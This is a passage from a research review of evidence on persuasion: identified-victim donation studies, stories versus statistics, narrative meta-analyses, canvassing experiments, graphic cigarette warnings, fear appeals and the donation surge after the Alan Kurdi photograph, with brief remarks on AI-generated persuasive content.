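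The upper end of the new interval corresponds to about 0.11 SD, or roughly 20 cents on the original $5 scale. The replication therefore rules out an effect close to the size Small and colleagues reported, though the original meta-analysis's 0.1 SD falls just inside the interval. It also leaves the findings about deliberation without support, because it found no gap in donations for a lesson to reduce.

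FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* likewise lists one attempt to repeat Kogut and Ritov's work, by Majumder and colleagues (2024), and records it as failed. They recruited 2,003 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept 1,835 after applying exclusion rules they had set in advance. The participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names, ages and pictures, then imagined they had just earned $5 and decided how much of it to give. Majumder and colleagues based their study on Kogut and Ritov's second experiment, which had 112 participants.

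Neither the number of children nor identifying them with a name and a picture made a reliable difference to donations or to how distressed people felt. The participants were responding to the appeal, though. Majumder and colleagues found that people offered 0.24 SD less for children with Russian names than for children with American ones and that, as in the original study, people who felt more distress offered more.

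### Possible reasons for the failures

Participants in both replications gave away hypothetical money, whereas participants in the Rokia study could donate real dollar bills. Giving hypothetical money costs nothing, which may raise everyone's answers and hide a difference between conditions. This is a fair objection to the replication by Maier and colleagues, and a large replication of the Rokia study with real cash would be worth running. It is a weaker explanation for the other failed replication, because Kogut and Ritov had used hypothetical money when they found their contrast between identified and unidentified children. Real money does not reliably produce the effect either. Hart and colleagues cite a trial by Lesner and Rasmussen, who sent real fundraising letters and found that people responded no better to an identifiable victim than to statistics.

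Online participants may skim an appeal that a student in a quiet room would read closely, but people recruited in the same way do show other biases in charitable giving. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, repeated four earlier studies with 1,403 Mechanical Turk participants and confirmed a preference for charities that seem to waste less (0.70 SD) and for helping one's own group (0.52 SD). This only partly answers the concern about skimming, because those preferences mostly involve comparing charities, which may depend less on feeling than responding to a child's story does.

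Familiarity with the effect is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because the original results give it some support. If a short lesson about the effect was enough to halve donations to Rokia, participants who had already heard of it might behave as though they had taken the lesson. The effect has continued to get publicity, with Deborah Small explaining in an interview with Social Science Bites (2023) that a specific hungry child raises more money than a statistic about tens of thousands. But familiarity with the original materials can't explain every failure to find the effect, since Hart and colleagues found none in their first experiment, for which they invented a charity and wrote new appeals.

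Changes to the design may have mattered too. Majumder and colleagues capped donations at $5, while the Israeli students could name any sum. Average offers were around $3, and in one condition about 36% of participants gave the maximum, which left less room for an appeal to raise donations. The replication also used slightly blurred photographs. These changes could have hidden a small effect, but they seem unlikely to have erased an effect that nearly doubled the students' offers.

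Hart and colleagues made the most informative change, which was to remove most of the differences between the original letters. In their second experiment, 1,085 Americans read almost the same text about hunger, concerning either Rokia or "girls across the East African country of Kenya". Each version came with a photograph of a child, a map or no picture. Participants learned that they might win $50 and said how much of it they would give away. Donations were practically identical for one girl and for many (p = 0.96), and the photograph made no significant difference either.

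Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, ran a harder test, in which helping an identified person meant helping fewer people. Some participants compared a medical project that could treat one identified patient with one that could treat three unidentified patients for the same money. Across his two studies of identification, with about 2,000 people in total, he found no preference for saving fewer identified lives over more unidentified ones.

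### Evidence from real fundraising

Even if the effect exists when people see a single appeal, it may disappear when they see several. Small and colleagues describe another experiment by Kogut and Ritov in which people gave more for one child than for a group when they saw only one of the requests, but similar amounts when they saw both. The same may happen on websites, which usually show many requests at once.

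In *Compassion for all*, Meier found that crowdfunding campaigns on GoFundMe raised more when they appeared to be helping more people. Based on this work, ERNOP (2025), a European network for research on philanthropy, suggests that fundraisers show one beneficiary when donors will see a single request, and five or six when donors will compare campaigns. However, the study did not randomly assign the number of beneficiaries. Meier controlled for each campaign's category and description, but campaigns for more people may also raise more because more friends share the link.

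Randomised trials give no clearer support for a general rule. *Do people donate more when they perceive a single beneficiary* reports a field experiment in which people who did volunteer work behaved as the identifiability effect predicts, but people who benefited from volunteers' work did the opposite. Hilmy, Lim and Riyanto (2025), in *Less is More?*, varied the number of beneficiaries shown per screen on an online donation page, and found that showing eight raised more money than showing three or ten. They were testing the number of choices rather than identification, but their result shows that page layout can affect how much people give.

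Recent work on concrete and numerical presentation is similarly mixed. According to *Cognitive abstraction increases prosociality when loyalty is valued lowly*, a concrete description of a cause works better for people who value loyalty highly, and an abstract one for people who value it little. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026) reviews research on charts that represent the people in the data to make viewers more compassionate, and concludes that these charts have at best a small effect on helping. Earlier studies of data visualisation relied on intentions or hypothetical choices, so its experiment lets participants donate part of their real payment.

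A trial registered in 2025, *Emotions vs Efficiency in Fundraising Appeals*, will compare the two kinds of appeal in the field and in a laboratory. With only about 87 people planned per group in each setting, it has a reasonable chance of detecting a difference of around 0.4 SD but very little chance of detecting one of 0.1 SD.

Donations do sometimes surge around a single victim, as they did for Jessica McClure and after the photograph of Alan Kurdi, a drowned Syrian boy. This is consistent with the experiments, since such cases get days of news coverage and we remember them because they were exceptional. Many more pictures of children raise very little, and a charity can't know beforehand which ones will raise a lot of money.

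### Support for policies

Most of this research concerns small gifts to strangers, and an effect on giving may not carry over to politics. A donor to Rokia only has to believe that $3 would help her, whereas a voter deciding on foreign aid has to judge whether a programme works, who should pay for it and whether the government is responsible. One child's case is little evidence about any of these, and the voter may see it as unrepresentative.

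Some earlier studies found that individual cases produced less support for policies than general descriptions did. Hart and colleagues describe work by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, whose participants supported welfare more after seeing poverty presented as a general problem than after a story about one poor person. In a separate study by Hart, people who read about the danger to many polar bears supported climate policy more than people who read about one bear, though the two groups did not differ in their willingness to change their own behaviour. A story about one person may lead the audience to hold that person responsible, which could explain the welfare result but presumably not the polar bear result.

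Researchers had usually measured either donations or policy support, and Hart and colleagues suspected that this explained why the two literatures disagreed, so they measured both. In their first experiment, 924 Americans read an appeal about one single mother, five single mothers, millions of single mothers, or one single mother together with the statistics. The mothers lived in either the United States or Kenya. Participants then said how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate and rated three proposed laws, including one to fund emergency food and shelter.

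The number of mothers had no significant effect on donations (p = 0.41) or policy support (p = 0.58). Policy support also did not differ significantly in the second experiment, with Rokia and the girls of Kenya (p = 0.22). Neither literature's effect appeared, so the experiments did not reproduce the conflict between them. Each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11 or more on the scale the researchers used, so both could have missed one as small as Lee and Feeley's average.

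Policy support was much higher when the mothers were American, but the proposed laws changed with the appeal. People who read about Kenyan mothers rated aid for Kenya, and those who read about American mothers rated domestic aid. The difference may simply reflect Americans' preference for spending public money on Americans, whatever they have just read.

Neither experiment had a group that read no appeal, so the results only compare the appeals with each other. They are discouraging for anyone hoping to build support for a refugee policy with an invented victim, but they come from single appeals of a few paragraphs, and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterward.

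## Personal stories compared with statistics

Voters often act on things they heard days or months earlier, so it matters which messages they remember. The 1980 mock trial provided some evidence that vivid messages gain an advantage with time. Three economists have since measured a similar delayed effect in detail, using stories and statistics.

### A restaurant review, one day later

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, asked people online to judge three imaginary products, including a restaurant. Each had a set of reviews, and participants estimated the chance that a review picked at random was positive. They knew that any number of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible starting guess was 50%. For one product, they then saw a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they read a story of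 six or seven sentences about a single review. In one story, Justin gets stale fish, sushi rolls that fall apart and a rude waiter, and decides never to go back. Participants learned nothing more about the third product. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning $30.

The next day, they estimated again without seeing the information again, so any change had to come from memory. The final sample was 985 people. The table shows how far each kind of information moved estimates away from 50% in the direction it supported.

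| | Immediately | One day later | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.63 pp | 5.60 pp | 73% |
| Story | 18.26 pp | 12.33 pp | 32% |
| Story minus statistic | −2.37 pp | 6.73 pp | – |

On the first day, the statistic persuaded people slightly more than the story did, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. A day later, the story's effect was more than twice as large as the statistic's. Researchers who measured only on the first day would have concluded that statistics persuade at least as well as stories.

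Vivid details in the stories, such as the stale fish and the rude waiter, seem to have added very little to their effect on the first day. Graeber and colleagues calculated that a single review with no description should move a rational person by 18.7 points, and the stories moved readers by almost exactly that much. This benchmark is only a calculation, because no group saw a single review without its story. The statistic also summarised several reviews, while the story described only one. The later result is therefore more worrying, because the weaker evidence ended up with more influence.

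### Why the stories lasted

Participants also wrote down what they remembered about each product. For stories, 61% correctly recalled what kind of information they had received and whether it was favourable, compared with 27% for statistics. When the information was a statistic, 7% could give the exact numbers.

Forgetting on this scale is enough to explain nearly the whole pattern. If everyone who remembered the information kept their full first-day shift and everyone else went back to 50%, the remaining effects would be about 11.2 points for stories and 5.5 for statistics, close to the observed 12.3 and 5.6. The researchers' own analysis supports this explanation, since stories had almost no advantage over statistics among people who remembered correctly.

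Graeber and colleagues attribute the forgetting mainly to interference, in which similar memories get in each other's way. Somebody trying to remember a restaurant's reviews may come up with the numbers for a different product, but stale sushi could only belong to the restaurant. They tested this idea in further experiments:

- They raised the number of products from one to three and then to six. The gap between stories and statistics grew.
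- They made the stories resemble each other more. The stories' effects became less persistent.
- They asked people who had received a statistic to imagine a typical review. The statistic was no more persuasive at first but had more influence a day later.

The last experiment comes closest to isolating vividness, because the researchers gave participants the same information and participants added the imagery themselves. It suggests that a vividness advantage can appear later even if there is none on the day of the experiment.

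Emotion seems to matter less than distinctive detail. Participants remembered the information correctly 61% of the time when the story's details were entirely good or entirely bad, 55% when they were mixed, and 49% when they were neutral, compared with 27% for statistics. Roughly two-thirds of the memory gap between stories and statistics remained even when the details were neutral.

It is hard to say how far this applies to politics. A social media feed contains far more competing messages than three sets of reviews, which might widen the gap. But a campaign that used AI to generate thousands of very similar stories might lose much of the advantage, because the stories would interfere with each other. The participants also had no earlier opinion of the restaurant, while voters often have firm views. The delay was only a day, and a politician can repeat a number until people know it by heart.

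### Stories that people know to disregard

A story may also keep some influence after people learn that it is worthless as evidence. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) had 1,500 people estimate what share of analysts' evaluations of imaginary companies were positive. Participants saw one analyst's verdict, good or bad, on each of four companies, and for two of these the verdict came with a short story that supported it. For each company, they then learned whether the information was about it or about an unrelated company. Information about an unrelated company should have had no effect on their estimates.

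After learning that the information was irrelevant, people who had seen only a verdict were still about 1 point away from where they should have been, while those given a story were 4.2 points away. The difference of about 3 points is almost purely an effect of vividness, since the verdict was the same and the story no longer carried any information. The difference persisted when participants had to confirm that they had read the correction, and even when they knew from the start that the information was irrelevant.

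Musolff and colleagues think that a story makes people picture a good or bad company, and that the picture remains after they discard the evidence. People reported more vivid images of the company after a discredited story than after a discredited verdict. When they described the company aloud, their tone of voice matched the direction of the story about twice as strongly as it matched that of the verdict. Neutral stories had no detectable lasting effect, so emotional content mattered more here than in the memory experiments. About a third of the average effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them.

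This gives some support to the Hungarian researchers' claim that deepfakes keep shaping attitudes after people learn they are false. However, the effect was small and involved companies nobody had heard of. Participants also learned only that the story was about a different company, whereas people who discover a deepfake learn that what it shows was made up.

### What the meta-analyses compare

Several meta-analyses have found that stories persuade, but they make different comparisons. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, compared people who received a narrative with people who did not, so their results don't show whether stories persuade more than factual messages. Exposure to a narrative had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that matched it and 0.19 with matching attitudes. The correlation for attitudes is equivalent to a difference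 of nearly 0.4 SD. For behaviour, the correlation was 0.23, based on only five studies.

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) draws on experiments with radio, television and film. Narratives had an effect of 0.236 SD compared with no message or an unrelated one. Their advantage over non-narrative messages containing equivalent information was 0.231 SD, but the confidence interval (−0.133 to 0.595) included zero. For beliefs, the estimated advantage was close to zero (0.008 SD). The 0.236 and 0.231 averages come from different experiments, and the second rests on only 14 comparisons, so their similarity is not good evidence that the non-narrative messages had almost no effect.

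Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of narratives may be that people choose to watch them. Participants in several studies enjoyed the narrative more than the factual version. But none of the experiments comparing the two formats let people decide whether to watch, so this idea is untested. The effects of narratives were smaller in the field (0.112 SD) than in laboratories (0.322 SD), although the field and laboratory studies differed in other ways too.

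The comparison closest to Graeber and colleagues' is between a personal anecdote and statistical evidence. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers and found that neither was more persuasive overall. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for example because the threat was severe, the issue concerned their health or it affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, the issue was unrelated to health or it affected other people.

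These conditions can conflict. A story about a refugee in danger involves a severe threat, which favours the anecdote, but the threat is to someone else, which favours statistics. A story about violent crime on the reader's own street would meet more of the conditions that favour anecdotes. An AI system that tailored stories to people's personal fears might therefore be more persuasive, but the evidence for these conditions comes from comparing studies that differed in many other ways.

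Whether stories or statistics persuade more also depends on what is measured. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics had a stronger effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had a stronger effect on intentions. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) similarly found that stories increased intentions and the sense of risk, while statistics affected attitudes only under some conditions. For example, a story about a flooded house might persuade someone to buy insurance without changing their view of how common floods are.

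Only one of these meta-analyses followed the same comparisons over time. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 studies that compared a single narrative with a non-narrative message, both immediately and after a delay of up to six months. Narratives had an advantage of 0.14 SD at first and 0.16 SD later, which was not a significant difference. The advantage should have grown if the effects of stories generally faded much more slowly than those of other messages, as they did in the review experiment.

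A few differences between the studies might explain their conflicting findings. A non-narrative health leaflet gives reasons and advice, which may be easier to remember than a bare number. Graeber and colleagues measured a factual belief, and in Oschatz and Marker's data the narrative advantage for beliefs rose from 0.02 to 0.11 SD, but the estimates are too imprecise to show a real increase. The length of the delay may also matter. Oschatz and Marker found that the advantage shrank by about 0.002 SD for each extra day between message and measurement. They described this as close to zero, but over two months it would add up to about 0.12 SD, most of the original advantage.

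### Absorption in a story

The usual explanation for why stories persuade is narrative transportation, in which people become so absorbed that they lose track of their surroundings and raise fewer objections. Ratcliff and Sun combined nine experiments in *Overcoming resistance through narratives* and found that narratives produced somewhat less counter-arguing than other messages, with a correlation of −0.13.

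People who are more absorbed in a story, an experience researchers call transportation, tend to agree with it more. A 2013 meta-analysis by Tukachinsky and Tokunaga put the correlation between transportation and beliefs and attitudes at 0.32. But this correlation could exist even if absorption doesn't persuade anyone. People who already agree with a story may find it easier to enjoy, and a well-written story may be both more absorbing and more convincing for separate reasons.

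Oschatz and Marker tried to calculate how much of narratives' persuasive advantage over other messages comes from transportation, the feeling of being absorbed in a story. Reading a narrative instead of another message increased transportation by 0.21, and the link between transportation and persuasion was 0.05. Multiplying the two gives about 0.01, less than a tenth of the total advantage of 0.14. When persuasion was measured after a delay, they found no reliable contribution from transportation. Few studies had measured transportation, so the calculation was unlikely to detect a modest role.

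Even a larger estimate would not show that absorption changes minds. The experiments randomly assigned people to stories or other messages, so they can show that stories are more absorbing, but they did not randomly assign absorption itself. The study of AI-assisted stories about a possible future has the same limitation. To vary absorption, researchers could give everyone the same story and interrupt some of the readers, but the interruptions would also make the content harder to follow.

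The process may differ between audiences. *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* describes three studies that used the same narrative and found different patterns of transportation and counter-arguing. If stories reduce scrutiny, they should help weak facts more than strong ones. *Strategic Storytelling* reports three experiments on this mechanism and concludes that combining facts with a story can increase or reduce persuasion.

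### Exchanging stories on the doorstep

The best evidence that stories can have lasting political effects comes from canvassing. A field experiment in South Florida, *Durably reducing transphobia*, found that a conversation of about 10 minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The canvassers used several techniques at once, so the result didn't show which mattered.

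Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, compared conversations with and without personal stories. In the autumn of 2018, canvassers in Tennessee and California visited voters to talk about unauthorised immigrants. They gave one group arguments and corrected common misconceptions. With a second group, they did the same but also exchanged stories, and listened without criticising anything voters said. They talked about immigrants they knew, or about their own lives if they were immigrants, and asked voters to describe a time when someone had shown them compassion. A third group had a one-minute chat about something else.

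The canvassers reached 2,374 people, who then received invitations to surveys that appeared unrelated to the visit. The table gives effects in standard deviations. Higher numbers mean more support for inclusive policies or less prejudice.

| Time after the visit | Policy: stories and arguments v unrelated chat | Policy: stories and arguments v arguments alone | Prejudice: stories and arguments v unrelated chat | Prejudice: stories and arguments v arguments alone |
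|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 1 month | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 3–6 months | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Arguments alone had no detectable effect. With the stories added, voters strongly supported an average of 33% of the inclusive policies, compared with 29% after the unrelated chat. The later effects on prejudice are less certain, and the difference between the two kinds of conversation was not significant after the first week. The figures include people who opened the door but ended the conversation early, so the effect on those who stayed would be larger. But an effect of 0.08 SD is only about 2 points on a 100-point scale with an SD of 25. Its persistence is more impressive than its size, since the visits took place during an election campaign in which Donald Trump repeatedly warned about immigration.

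The experiment does not isolate the effect of hearing a story. Conversations with stories lasted 11 minutes on average, compared with 5 minutes for arguments alone. Voters in the longer conversations also talked about themselves to someone who listened respectfully. Canvassers encouraged them to say aloud what the stories implied, so some may have persuaded themselves. Any of these factors could have produced the difference in persuasion, and all of them are absent when a story appears in an advertisement or a social media post.

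Later experiments narrowed down which stories matter. In a second experiment, on prejudice against transgender people, Kalla and Broockman had canvassers show some voters a video instead of exchanging personal stories with them. In the video, a transgender woman described how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilet. These conversations also reduced prejudice, although neither the canvasser nor the voter knew the woman. In a third experiment, canvassers exchanged stories by telephone, and the average effect was smaller, at 0.04 SD.

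In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) compared three kinds of story across three field studies and a survey experiment. Voters could recall a similar experience of their own, talk about someone they knew from a group facing prejudice, or hear about the experiences of someone in that group. Using only the third kind did not weaken the effect on prejudice, which makes the approach easier to reproduce at scale than if it depended on voters' own memories. But in the field studies the stories were part of a conversation, so those studies don't show whether the same stories would have a lasting effect when people read or watch them.

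## Graphic warnings on cigarette packs

In most experiments on vivid messages, researchers show people a message once and then ask what they think. Cigarette packs allow a tougher test, because smokers see the same image many times a day and researchers can check whether those smokers quit. In 2001, Canada became the first country to put pictures of the harms of smoking on packs, and more than 120 countries now require them. The US Congress ordered such pictures in 2009, but tobacco companies sued. A federal appeals court ruled against the proposed images in 2012, saying that the regulator had "not provided a shred of evidence" that they reduce smoking.

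### A trial on smokers' own packs

*Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized trial of 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina. Each week for four weeks, participants brought in eight days' worth of cigarettes, and staff stuck labels on the packs. Half of the participants got labels that covered the top half of the front and back with a picture of a health harm and a text warning. The other half got one of the text warnings that American packs have carried on the side since 1985. Participants smoked about nine cigarettes a day, so someone who looked at the pack once per cigarette would have seen the warning roughly 250 times.

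| Outcome after four weeks | Text only | Pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped for a day or more to try to quit | 34.0% | 40.0% | 6.0 pp |
| Had not smoked for the past 7 days | 3.8% | 5.7% | 1.9 pp |
| Intention to quit (1–4) | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.17 |
| Fear caused by the warning (1–5) | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.63 |
| Thinking about the harms of smoking (1–5) | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.14 |
| Perceived likelihood of harm (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.03 |

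The difference in quit attempts is about 0.14 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 percentage points. The evidence on quitting itself is weaker, with an interval of 0.1 to 3.7 points. These effects are small for an individual but could be large across a country. Brewer and colleagues point out that a national advertising campaign produced an estimated 1.64 million quit attempts by raising the rate only 3.7 points.

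The 6-point advantage can't be credited to vividness alone, because the pictorial labels were also bigger, more prominent and differently worded, and any of these could have helped. Participants reported their own quitting and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Taking part may also have affected quitting, since only about 26% of the text-only group had tried to quit in the month before the trial, though the researchers asked about quitting more often once the trial began.

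The pictures changed how smokers felt much more than what they believed. They caused more fear and disgust and prompted more conversations about the warnings, but barely changed smokers' estimates of their own risk. According to a report by UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, a later analysis attributed the effect to the pictures being upsetting and memorable. As with absorption in stories, the researchers did not assign the feelings at random. The explanation is still plausible, because most smokers already know that smoking is dangerous and would learn little from a picture of diseased lungs.

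Not every trial has found that beliefs stay the same. Evans, Peters and colleagues (2015) also gave smokers modified packs for four weeks. In *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers*, they linked the negative feelings that graphic labels produced to higher perceived risk and stronger intentions to quit.

### Laboratory results and later trials

Laboratory experiments had suggested larger effects. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) combined 37 experiments with a total of 33,613 participants. Nearly all measured reactions immediately after a single session, often with a picture of a pack on a computer screen, and only one measured smoking. Compared with text, pictures increased both negative feelings and intentions to quit by 0.54 SD. They had no detectable effect on how likely people thought they were to be harmed by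 smoking (0.02 SD).

In Brewer and colleagues' trial, which put the pictures on smokers' own packs, the effect converted to the same units was about 0.58 SD for negative feelings, close to the laboratory figure, but only about 0.15 SD for intentions, much smaller than in the laboratory. The size of this gap is uncertain because the intention estimates varied widely between laboratory studies. Still, predictions based on the laboratory results would probably have overestimated the effect of real packs on smokers' intentions.

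People's own ratings are an even poorer guide. In the laboratory studies, participants rated pictures 0.79 SD higher than text for motivating them to quit, and 1.09 SD higher for motivating other people. Ratings of how well the warnings would discourage smoking also depended on the study's design. Pictures had an advantage of 1.37 SD when the same people saw both kinds of warning, but 0.51 SD when separate groups saw one kind each. Seeing a gruesome warning next to a plain one probably makes it look more powerful, but smokers in a shop don't usually get to compare them.

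Two smaller trials, with 56 and 202 smokers, found no effect on behaviour. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) reports a longer trial with 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. For three months, one group could buy cigarettes from the researchers in their usual packs, another in blank packs without branding, and a third in Australian packs with pictures such as a gangrenous foot. Smokers with graphic packs came to enjoy their cigarettes less than those with their usual packs and thought more often about quitting (by 0.55 SD). But they didn't smoke noticeably less, and saliva tests for cotinine, a chemical the body makes from nicotine, found no difference either.

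At the end of the trial, 5.5% of the graphic-pack group and 4.7% of the usual-pack group had gone 30 days without a cigarette. The trial had fewer than 120 people in each group and would have needed nearly 2,000 to detect the modest effect on quitting that Brewer and colleagues found. But its results on consumption make a reduction of more than about two cigarettes a day unlikely. Participants bought many of their cigarettes elsewhere, which reduced their exposure to the pictures.

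In *Waterpipe-specific pictorial health warning labels are effective in reducing subjective measures*, Shaukat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) had 100 young adults smoke a waterpipe in two 45-minute sessions, one with a pictorial warning on the device and one with no warning. The warning reduced both puffing and exposure to toxic chemicals. The experiment didn't test a warning without a picture, so it can't show whether one would have worked as well.

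National data are inconclusive. Strong and colleagues cite one analysis of Canadian data that linked pictorial warnings to less smoking, and another, covering 60 countries, that found no such link. Governments often introduce the pictures alongside higher taxes or smoking bans, so the effect of the pictures is hard to isolate.

### What happens when people keep seeing the pictures

Repetition gives an image more chances to work, but people can also get used to it. In Brewer and colleagues' four-week trial, the difference in quit attempts had appeared by the second week, but the trial was too short to show whether it would last.

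Surveys that follow smokers for years show some decline in the warnings' impact. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a systematic review, describes a study in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States in which both graphic and text warnings lost some of their impact over time. The Canadian warnings, which had pictures, lost less than the British ones. Another study in the review found that smokers' negative feelings about the pictures grew over time in Australia but weakened in Mexico. Warnings therefore seem to lose some impact often, but not always, and pictures may slow the loss.

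Governments try to limit wear-out by changing the images. Canada rotates its pictures and replaced the set in 2012 and again in 2024, when it also became the first country to require warnings on the cigarettes themselves, as *Evaluating early implementation of the innovative Canadian policy of cigarette stick warnings* recounts. A propagandist with an image generator could replace pictures every day. It isn't clear how much daily changes would help, since people may tire of the theme as well as the picture.

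### Frightening people and telling them what to do

Graphic warnings are a kind of fear appeal, a message that describes a threat and recommends a way to avoid it. The largest review of these messages is Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues' *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis of 248 samples with 27,372 participants. Compared with a milder message or none, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 SD (95% CI 0.22 to 0.35).

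In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, highly frightening messages were no more persuasive than moderately frightening ones (−0.05 SD, 95% CI −0.34 to 0.24). Fear appeals that used pictures or video had an average effect of 0.20 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for those that used text. This doesn't support the idea that frightening pictures persuade better than frightening text. It isn't evidence that text works better either, because the intervals overlap and the messages differed in other ways.

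It mattered more whether the message assured people that the recommended action would work or that they were capable of taking it. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 SD when they gave either assurance and 0.21 SD when they gave neither. This comparison is between studies, but some individual experiments show the same pattern. In one by Wong and Cappella, the threat had an effect on intentions of 0.81 SD with such an assurance and no effect without it (−0.01 SD). Each comparison included almost 280 people.

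Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the effect of telling people that an action works from that of telling them they can do it. Messages stating that the action works, such as that a vaccine prevents tetanus, had an effect of 0.35 SD on intentions and behaviour, compared with 0.18 SD for messages without such a statement. Telling people they could take the action made no clear difference (0.29 against 0.31 SD). However, only one experiment in their collection varied the two assurances independently, so they could not determine whether a message needs both.

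Brewer and colleagues removed a quitline number from their pictures because tobacco companies had challenged it in lawsuits. They suspect the warnings would have worked better with the number, since fear fades quickly and a frightened smoker needs something to do right away.

### Defensive avoidance

Critics argue that frightening people may lead them to protect themselves from the message instead of the danger. *Appeal to fear in health care* traces this idea to Janis and Feshbach (1953), who described how anxious audiences may forget a message, lose interest in it or play down the threat. Psychologists call this defensive avoidance. Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue that people usually react this way when they doubt they can deal with a threat, and that fear appeals therefore work only in rare circumstances.

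Some evidence supports them. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok included only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it, and that measured behaviour. They found just six, and in these the effect of the threat depended on whether people felt able to respond. Other evidence is also weakest on behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

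The critics also suggest why campaigns keep using shocking images. *Reactions to threatening health messages* (ten Hoor, Peters and colleagues, 2012) suggests that people find it hard to predict defensive reactions, and so overestimate how well frightening messages work. This fits the high ratings that participants gave pictorial warnings in the laboratory.

Tannenbaum and colleagues reply that they found no condition in which fear appeals backfired on average, even when the message offered no reassurance. Some individual experiments did find negative effects, but many of these were small. Brewer, Hall and Noar answer Kok and colleagues with evidence from the pack trial in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting* (2018). Pictures do provoke resistance. In Noar and colleagues' meta-analysis, they irritated and angered people more than text did, by 0.50 SD. But these reactions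 don't seem to cancel the benefit. Noar and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which smokers who tried to avoid the pictures were just as likely as those who didn't to think about them and to take steps toward quitting.

Strong and colleagues also recorded sales. Their participants bought an average of 38 graphic packs, compared with 42 of the usual packs and 35 blank ones. Since blank packs sold even less than graphic ones, the participants may have disliked the unfamiliar olive packaging rather than avoided the images.

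Overall, the evidence is against a general backfire effect, but it is consistent with the critics' narrower claim that fear has little effect on smokers who don't think they can quit. Pack warnings are also unusually hard to avoid, because a smoker has to pick up the pack to get a cigarette, whereas someone who finds a political video upsetting can scroll past it.

### From cigarettes to politics

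Many smokers already want to quit, so the pictures in Brewer and colleagues' trial may have pushed them to act on that wish. The San Diego smokers, who weren't ready to quit, showed no clear change in behaviour. The political equivalent would be getting supporters to vote or donate rather than converting opponents. This difference also matters for AI conversations that ask people to act.

Graphic warnings also show smokers something that could happen to them, such as a gangrenous foot, whereas most political messages about crime, war or migration show things happening to other people. Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals had an effect of 0.55 SD on intentions and behaviour when the topic was cancer and 0.27 SD when it was smoking, but only 0.06 SD, the smallest effect for any category, when it was the environment or society. That category is the closest to politics in their data,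 although it includes just 11 comparisons with 2,228 people, and few of the messages tested would have resembled an election advertisement.

A smoker can also remove much of the threat by quitting, while one voter can do very little about a war. But voting takes one trip to a polling station, whereas quitting means resisting cigarettes every day. Tannenbaum and colleagues found larger effects when messages recommended a one-off action (0.43 SD) than a repeated one (0.21 SD), so in this respect the cigarette results may understate how much a frightening message could affect voting.

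Few political campaigns could show somebody the same image 250 times in a month, and any that tried would face opponents with images of their own. Tobacco companies put attractive branding on their packs, but they don't print a rebuttal next to the warning picture. On a contested topic, the audience may already have another threat in mind. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to show the danger of refusing vaccines, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. The pictures may have made parents more afraid for their children without changing what they thought the danger was.

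## The Alan Kurdi photograph and the AI image "All Eyes on Rafah"

On 2 September 2015, a small boat carrying refugees from Turkey to Greece capsized soon after leaving the shore. Five people drowned, including three-year-old Alan Kurdi, his mother and his brother. More than 20 million people on social media saw a photograph of Alan's body lying face down on a Turkish beach, and newspapers around the world put it on their front pages. Because almost everyone had seen the photograph, researchers couldn't show it to some people and withhold it from others, as they could with picture warnings on cigarette packs. Most of the evidence on its effects therefore compares people before and after it appeared.

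### Donations after the photograph

The Swedish Red Cross opened a fund for Syrian refugees on 4 August, about four weeks before the photograph appeared, so its records show how much people gave before and after. The figures below leave out single gifts of more than a million kronor.

| Period | Average given per day (kronor) | Compared with the week before |
|---|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 | – |
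| First week after | 1,908,437 | 56 times as much |
| Second week after | 404,626 | 12 times as much |
| Sixth week after | 57,990 | 1.7 times as much |

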